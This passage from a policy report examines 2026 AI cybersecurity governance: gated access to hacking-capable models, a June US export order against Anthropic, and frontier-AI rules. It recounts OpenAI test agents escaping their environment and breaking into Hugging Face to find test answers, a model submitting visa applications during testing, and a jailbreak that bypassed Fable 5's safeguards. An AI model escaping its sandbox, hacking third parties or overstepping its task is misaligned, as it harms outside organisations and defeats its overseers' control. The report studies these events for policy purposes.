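Baloo mainly objects that the people who write access rules assume attackers and defenders start from roughly the same position. Defenders are usually short of time, staff and money. A large bank can make up for a missing AI tool by hiring people, but a small firm or a town council can't. Restricting the tools may widen the gap between organisations that can defend themselves and those that can't, and everyone who uses the weaker organisations' software shares the risk. She compares the restrictions to American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she says mainly delayed defenders.

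Anthropic has responded by giving more customers the model's results without direct access to it, as Claude Security does. In August, it began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside products that hospitals, utilities and others already use. This should help small firms that can afford the products. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software. It is less clear that the credits are what maintainers need, because they pay for more use of Claude and maintainers are short of time.

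Maintainers also have trouble telling which reports are urgent. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. A working exploit is the best way to settle such a disagreement, but the public models refuse to write one. The outside firms that check Anthropic's findings can do this work for maintainers, but they are also the bottleneck.

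The gates hinder independent researchers more in some tasks than in others. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software. Uren notes that researchers are getting better at finding flaws with open-weight models, so exclusion hurts them less in that task. But they have no good free substitute when they need to prove that a difficult flaw is exploitable. Some can apply to OpenAI for access as individuals. Even well-qualified defenders can lose access, as those in allied countries did in June under a US government order.

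Attackers and defenders excluded by a gate can download the same open-weight models, so the gate takes roughly the same capability away from both. But they would have used it differently. A difficult exploit may be the main thing an attacker wants from a model, while most defenders need one only occasionally, so a gate on exploit writing probably hinders attackers more. Defenders constantly do other work, such as analysing past attacks, that attackers hardly need. A gate that blocks this work by mistake harms defenders and does almost nothing to stop attackers.

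### The break-in at Hugging Face

This kind of mistake happened in July 2026, during the attack on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The attacker turned out to be a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers that protect its public products. The test, ExploitGym, asks models to exploit software and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. Some got stuck, found a way out of the test environment and went looking for the answers. They guessed that Hugging Face might have them and broke into its systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July.

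Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring helped it notice the intrusion. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. Its investigators had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first gave the log to leading commercial models, but it was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

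The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own servers. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company, which would have been a good reason to do so anyway.

When Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. Its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI says its monitoring of models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the monitoring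 wasn't running on that test.

Brian Williamson, a policy consultant writing for CEPA, took the incident as evidence that restrictions at best delay attackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage. He overstated the Chinese model's role when he wrote that it had defused the danger, since Hugging Face says it used the model to reconstruct the attack. But he is right that the safeguards hindered the victim and did nothing to restrain the intruder.

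They could not have restrained it, because OpenAI had turned its own safeguards off. This is a serious criticism of how OpenAI tested its models, but a weak argument against safeguards on the products it sells. In later tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Hugging Face itself said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

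The refusals also contradicted Anthropic's own published categories, which list responding to attacks as benign use. Checking users' identities beforehand would help more than adjusting the classifier again, because the classifier can't easily tell an investigator from an attacker.

OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. Such approval will help the next victim only if it is in place before the attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test in advance a capable model they can run themselves. A company that follows this advice will probably choose an open-weight model, in which case the gates will hinder it much less. A company that forbids its staff to use Chinese models will have fewer to choose from.

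## What happened when the US government restricted two models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. As a result, almost everyone lost access to the models for two to three weeks. The order worked within hours, which shows that a state can control a hosted model when the host is on its territory. But the bypass that prompted the order seems to have been minor, the legal basis was doubtful, and many of the people who lost access were defenders. Some of these problems came from how officials handled this case, but any government that tried the same thing would face the others.

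### Three days on sale

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that nobody had objected.

According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had already threatened Anthropic with export controls around the start of June, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic had ended the company's access without needing a threat.

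On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that people could jailbreak the new models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's side instead says the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, but was given no details. The letter arrived that evening, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

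Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter. It required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

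In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French student in Boston would count unless she had a green card. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign persons. A billing address doesn't show a customer's citizenship, and a business that builds Claude into its own product may have thousands of users whom Anthropic never sees.

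### What Amazon's researchers had found

The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers no added capability and would get the lowest rating on the severity scale Anthropic later proposed.

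Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and she agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had found the flaws by asking the questions any defender would ask.

Administration officials described something much worse in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the workaround opened up the full hacking ability of the more advanced model. Anthropic's version is more convincing because Anthropic named the tasks and the models, whereas officials did not publish their evidence.

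Anthropic's comparison shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy ones, but it doesn't show what Fable 5 might have done with the same prompts on code too hard for weaker models. AISI's tests before the launch are arguably more worrying than anything known about Amazon's, because AISI sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row.

### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who used to run AI policy at the White House, gave the administration's side the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner both sides trusted had reported the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused, so the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls,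 and that it wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

An unnamed White House official also said that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, and felt it had "proof". According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information but promised nothing, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Sources close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat when officials first called.

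The best account on the record comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reported his testimony to a House committee in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the testing centre in the same department. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said the law didn't require them to.

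Officials also gave other reasons for the restrictions. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not mention this when they discussed the jailbreak. Other officials complained mostly about Anthropic's attitude.

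These concerns need different remedies. A new classifier can block a jailbreak, but it doesn't make a government network safer. If the worry was Chinese access to Mythos, stricter checks on Anthropic's partners would have helped more than taking Fable 5 away from the public. The letter didn't include a reason, so Anthropic had to learn from meetings what would satisfy the government.

The order also singled out one company. An official told Axios that no other model had matched Mythos, which is plausible for the model's full ability but not for the simple tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, as law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks denied that the disputes were connected. This does not prove that the government wanted to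 punish Anthropic, but officials could have answered that suspicion more easily if they had applied a published standard to every developer.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

BIS normally controls exports through public rules and a list of items that need a licence. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for something. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

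Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives this concern some factual basis. But the regulation covers particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners.

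Even if the government is allowed to control these models, it still has to show that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses one. Rozenshtein considers three things that might count as the export.

The weights are the clearest case, because whoever receives them has the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay with the company, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some researchers who might be needed to fix the problem.

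The regulations define technology broadly enough that a model's answer might qualify if someone needs it to develop or use another controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This could justify blocking certain answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone build.

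The order actually restricted access to the running model, where the legal case for export controls is weakest. A user sends text and gets text back without seeing the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power, though they may only have wanted to remove doubt.

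The government's best reply may be that access to a model can gradually leak what its weights contain through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to compiled programs. People can, with much effort, work backwards from a compiled program to its source code, but the regulations don't treat showing the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make access to it an export.

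Four House members from both parties asked, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler answered in July that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same process as licences. His answer describes how BIS handles the letters, but it doesn't settle whether a letter that relies on that part of the Act can skip its procedure.

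A customer made some of these arguments to a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later. That may make it harder to get a ruling, because courts are often reluctant to decide disputes about orders no longer in force. If no court rules, the government could use the same theory against another company.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted.

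The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government mainly wanted to know who the users were. Anthropic had ordinarily chosen its Mythos partners itself, but now the Commerce Department had to approve the list, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time".

The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this without any public order, and OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step. Two weeks earlier, one person familiar with the Anthropic letter had told Axios that the letter amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would want to cross the White House.

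Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The visible technical change was the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. It stops attackers from getting something out of Fable 5 that they could already get from Kimi K2.7, and honest programmers pay for it with more false alarms. Anthropic also made four commitments:

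- to give government agencies earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help with the testing
- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security
- to work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard

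Anthropic was already doing some of this, and none of the four lets the government veto a release. Early access to the safeguards is probably the most valuable, since it would let officials find a way to bypass them before a model goes on sale.

Anthropic reported that CAISI thought highly of both the original and the updated safeguards. That opinion is awkward for the government, because officials had treated the original safeguards as broken and Kessler named CAISI as the body that assesses frontier models. CAISI may have formed its opinion only after the order, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw worth fixing. But Lutnick's public explanation did not mention CAISI's opinion, so the only account of it comes from Anthropic, whose case it supports.

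### Who lost access

The customer that sued was Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. Legion said that it had instantly lost the tool central to its development work and that the harm was "existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). "Existential" is probably an exaggeration, since Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But changing models isn't always simple. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for internal tools that sent requests to Fable 5 automatically, and warned that a replacement model might need its own review under customer contracts or industry rules.

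The loss also affected security work. The White House had wanted American companies and agencies to use advanced models to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had anything similar. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the order risked wasting that opportunity. American organisations on the approved list lost access for two weeks, a small part of the roughly seven months' head start that Glasswing's first partners had on network attacks. Foreign partners waited longer, and on 30 June, after the legal restriction had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore their access to Mythos 5.

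Allied governments worried more broadly about relying on American models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of doing so. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same argument. Governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts, which showed that the risk was no longer theoretical. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the danger lies mostly in the future, because basic security failures still account for most successful break-ins, but that it will grow as defenders come to depend on these models.

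Few countries can solve this by building their own frontier model. The cost of training one rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running such systems. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states should instead negotiate guarantees of access, run models on hardware they control, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a backup. The last option has a political drawback, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

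The order may also have pushed customers towards those models. Five Democratic senators said in an August letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) that one Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order. Share prices rise for many reasons, and this doesn't show that any customer switched. An analyst named Chorzempa made a stronger, more general argument in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), saying that any use of export controls encourages "the development of alternative suppliers". Axios gave the example of China's restrictions on rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), which led other countries to start looking for their own supplies.

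Some Europeans saw the order as a way for Washington to cut them off. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that this is a misreading. The models became unavailable in the United States too, and the order probably covered foreigners simply because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

Developers can be unpredictable as well, so a foreign customer has to trust both the company and its government. Ferren recalls that on 11 June, the day before the order, Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy it.

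### Faults of this order and limits of any order

The order's breadth is the hardest part to defend. Amazon's technique bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, but trusted partners already had Mythos 5 without most of those safeguards, so the technique gave no new reason to withdraw Mythos 5. Restricting access by nationality was also odd. If Anthropic had been able to check citizenship, the order would have let American criminals keep using Fable 5 with the bypass still working, while blocking legitimate foreign users such as a hospital in Toronto.

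A narrower order could have required Anthropic to block the technique by a certain date, or covered only the countries named in the regulation. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish a control based on technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models concerned the government.

Some haste would be reasonable if someone published an easy universal jailbreak for a model as capable as Mythos 5, because waiting even a week could be disastrous. In this case, a free model could find the flaws, and a few days spent comparing models would have shown this. Officials can answer that the pressure worked, because Anthropic trained the new classifier and expanded its commitments only after the order. It is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have done the same if officials had shown it the evidence and given it a week.

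Any government would have to keep some details secret, because it can't publish a working jailbreak and some evidence about foreign spies has to stay classified. Officials can still give the company their reasons in private and let it respond. The five senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, but asked for notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal. Anthropic says it too wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process.

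Better procedure would not solve every problem. The government learned of the bypass from Amazon, which had commercial ties to Anthropic and sells its own AI models. Any government that relies on companies for warnings needs testers who can check those warnings quickly, and it needs to listen to the testers before it acts. Allies would still depend on another country's decision, although advance notice and guaranteed access for their cybersecurity agencies would make that easier to accept. Even a perfectly drafted order to Anthropic would not have restricted Kimi K2.7.

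Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to develop more rules for releasing frontier models. For the interim, he pointed to the president's voluntary scheme from early June and said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

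## What do laws and official schemes require now?

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model that can hack. The federal review scheme is formally voluntary, although the largest American developers would take a serious risk by ignoring it. California makes those companies publish their risk assessments but can't stop a release. The European Commission has the clearest legal power to force a model off the market, but it doesn't approve models in advance either. Three bills in Congress would go further, but none is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

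### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the basis of the federal scheme. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs slightly from the usual summary, which is that the order asks developers to show their models to the government a month before public release.

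The scheme applies to a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials, based on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Most other rules for frontier models apply above a set amount of training compute. Developers can calculate that amount themselves, but it is a poor measure of hacking ability because a small, efficient model could stay under the limit and still write exploits. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability directly, but developers can't run it and have to ask whether their model qualifies. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test and for foreign governments to learn which attacks worry the NSA. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold makes sense.

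A developer that takes part gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", so the period ends with the first limited release rather than the public release. Had the scheme existed in the spring, officials could have examined Mythos Preview before Apple or Microsoft received it. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that released its model two days after handing it over would arguably have complied. The order sets no date for a developer that skips the partners and releases to everyone at once.

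An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The wait affects defenders as well as developers. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind frontier models, a 90-day wait uses up roughly 43% to 75% of the time in which defenders could have the better tools, compared with 14% to 25% for a 30-day wait.

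Testers need time. AISI was still improving its jailbreak methods when Anthropic released Fable 5. Given a month, officials would probably have learned much more about how strong the safeguards were.

The order gives nobody the power to block a release. One clause states that the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. But the clause limits only that section, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's models. Officials had been given 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, but Anthropic released Fable 5 after seven. The government therefore had no agreed procedure for handling Amazon's warning, which may have made the restrictions more likely.

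Early testing also predates the June order. The Commerce Department already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to see their major models before and after release, and GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports similar agreements with three more companies. CAISI leads that work. The order's main additions are the NSA's secret threshold and a government role in choosing the trusted partners. The second may prove more important, because it also gives the government influence over who goes without access.

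Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, complained that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the definition was too narrow, or the review was too short.

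### The order's help for defenders

Much of the order is about defence. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, the government's cybersecurity agency CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches for flaws, check the findings, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute the patches. Companies do not have to take part.

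Project Glasswing's open-source work has been slowest at these stages, so a clearinghouse with enough skilled staff could help maintainers more than a stricter gate would. It is doubtful that the clearinghouse will have enough staff, because the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for 2027. The service also warned that attackers might target the model details and threat data that federal systems would hold.

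CISA also has to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These organisations are among the least likely to get into a developer's own programme.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Officials who restrict a model therefore work for one of its most important customers.

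The only part of the order aimed directly at attackers directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It relies on existing hacking and fraud laws, which are binding, and the order creates no new offence.

### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary scheme's detailed terms were final but did not describe them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms went to the White House the next day to discuss the terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details.

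The order does not explain this secrecy. It calls for a classified benchmark, which is a test, but not for classified rules. Officials could publish how long a review normally takes, who conducts it and what a developer can do if it disagrees with the result, without revealing any test questions.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy. A small company may never build a model that crosses the threshold, but it has to plan without knowing where the threshold is or what happens to a model that crosses it. Its largest competitors took part in discussing the terms.

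In September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) supported the administration's general aims but objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models. The objection is reasonable even if the reviews are a good idea. Without seeing the terms, Congress and the public can't tell whether officials are testing models for dangerous abilities, choosing favoured customers or both.

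### The September accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Trump signed a separate executive order the same day. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that order only requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order does not affect who may release or use a model.

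The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and it has four layers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them as follows:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
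- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

Under the accord, companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. This was a response to several incidents in which models under test reached outside systems, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models. The accord therefore addresses unintended actions by models at least as much as deliberate misuse by customers. It has no rules on who should get a model that can write exploits, and no one outside a company can use it to stop a release.

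The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions that laws might eventually be appropriate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord initially had no deadlines. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, later agreed dates with the companies. The White House published the commitments on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

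| Date | What each of the six companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

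The companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. This order may be reasonable, since an experienced auditor could help write better standards. But the companies will have chosen both the auditors and the standards, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every December deadline by signing a contract, appointing some staff and publishing a plan.

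The task force may still lead to stricter rules. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it formally adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, the first of which is cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. By then it had taken what officials called its first "action". A State Department spokesman said the action responded to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

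### How voluntary is the American scheme?

A company that refuses to take part breaks no law, but a large American developer has good reasons to cooperate. The main ones are the June export letter and Kessler's remark to Congress that companies knew his bureau had other tools.

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that the letter had an effect. Around the same time, the Commerce Department was approving the users of Mythos 5. For a few weeks, the government had a say in who could use the newest models from both companies, though no published rule gave it a general power to control access.

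*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed licensing system as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. This seems too strong for the year as a whole. The public record shows one formal restriction, which lasted under three weeks, and one requested delay. It doesn't show that officials approve every important release. The description may be accurate for the most capable models, but the framework's secrecy makes this impossible to check.

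The Trump administration has been much more forceful about who gets a model than about how companies make it safe. It threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties over foreign access, but when it asked six companies to improve their controls and hire auditors, Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The scheme is much more voluntary for some developers than for others. Anthropic or OpenAI could refuse a review, but only at a large commercial risk. A small American company could probably refuse without anyone noticing, unless its model became good at hacking. A Chinese developer that publishes weights has little reason to join and little to fear from an export letter.

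### Three bills in Congress

Lawmakers have proposed replacing this informal pressure with legal powers. Hashim and colleagues compare the three main bills as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a conventional licence. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would need approval based on tests by independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer and two other House members, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Like the MONITOR Act, Representative Lori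 Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations, but it has no binding federal safety standards.

Under MONITOR, a model stays unreleased until somebody approves it, so a slow decision mainly hurts the developer and its customers. If officials instead have to intervene to stop a release, a slow decision may let a dangerous model out. Both kinds of delay are harmful when open-weight models match a model's hacking skills within months. A licensing office that took four months over each application could use up all the time defenders have before attackers get the same skills.

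FRONTIER has no standards for what makes a model dangerous. If the government can block a dangerous model without defining the term, the company and officials will have to argue about it case by case, as they did over Amazon's bypass in June. Binding standards wouldn't end such disputes, but both sides would know what evidence they needed.

Government evaluators can test models using classified information about real attackers, which a private firm may not have. But few people can judge a difficult browser exploit, and private organisations may find it easier than governments to hire them. If developers can choose and pay their own evaluators, as companies do with financial auditors, some will look for lenient ones.

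SAFE AI's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them. A licence required only for releases would not have covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That liability fits the Hugging Face case well, but it is less clear that it would cover an attack by a criminal who deliberately tells a model to break into a company.

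The draft would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues say no other proposal in Congress goes that far, and they consider the draft the strongest of the three bills.

The bill's weakness is that most of its provisions would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Even if Congress passed it in June 2027, those provisions would not take effect until around the end of 2028. At the lags AISI measured in July, open-weight developers could catch up with the leading closed models two to four times in those 18 months.

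All three bills are unlikely to become law. They expire with the current Congress on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats wrote or co-wrote all three and will control the new Congress, but only SAFE AI currently has a Republican sponsor, and Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

### California and New York

In the United States, only states have binding rules written specifically for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

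Such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and describes any role outside evaluators played. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The model does not need California's approval, but the state's Attorney General can seek fines for violations.

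The duty to comply with the framework matters because, before SB 53, a company that broke its own policy mostly risked embarrassment. Anthropic may now be breaking the law if it omits any safeguards its published framework promises for a model that can run whole attacks by itself. It can still weaken such a promise, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The law covers only a narrow set of cyberattacks. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a ransomware gang that directed a model step by step could therefore fall outside the definition even if it did enormous damage.

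Incident reporting has a similar gap. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law's definition mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already caused harm. It also covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in physically hurt nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under this law.

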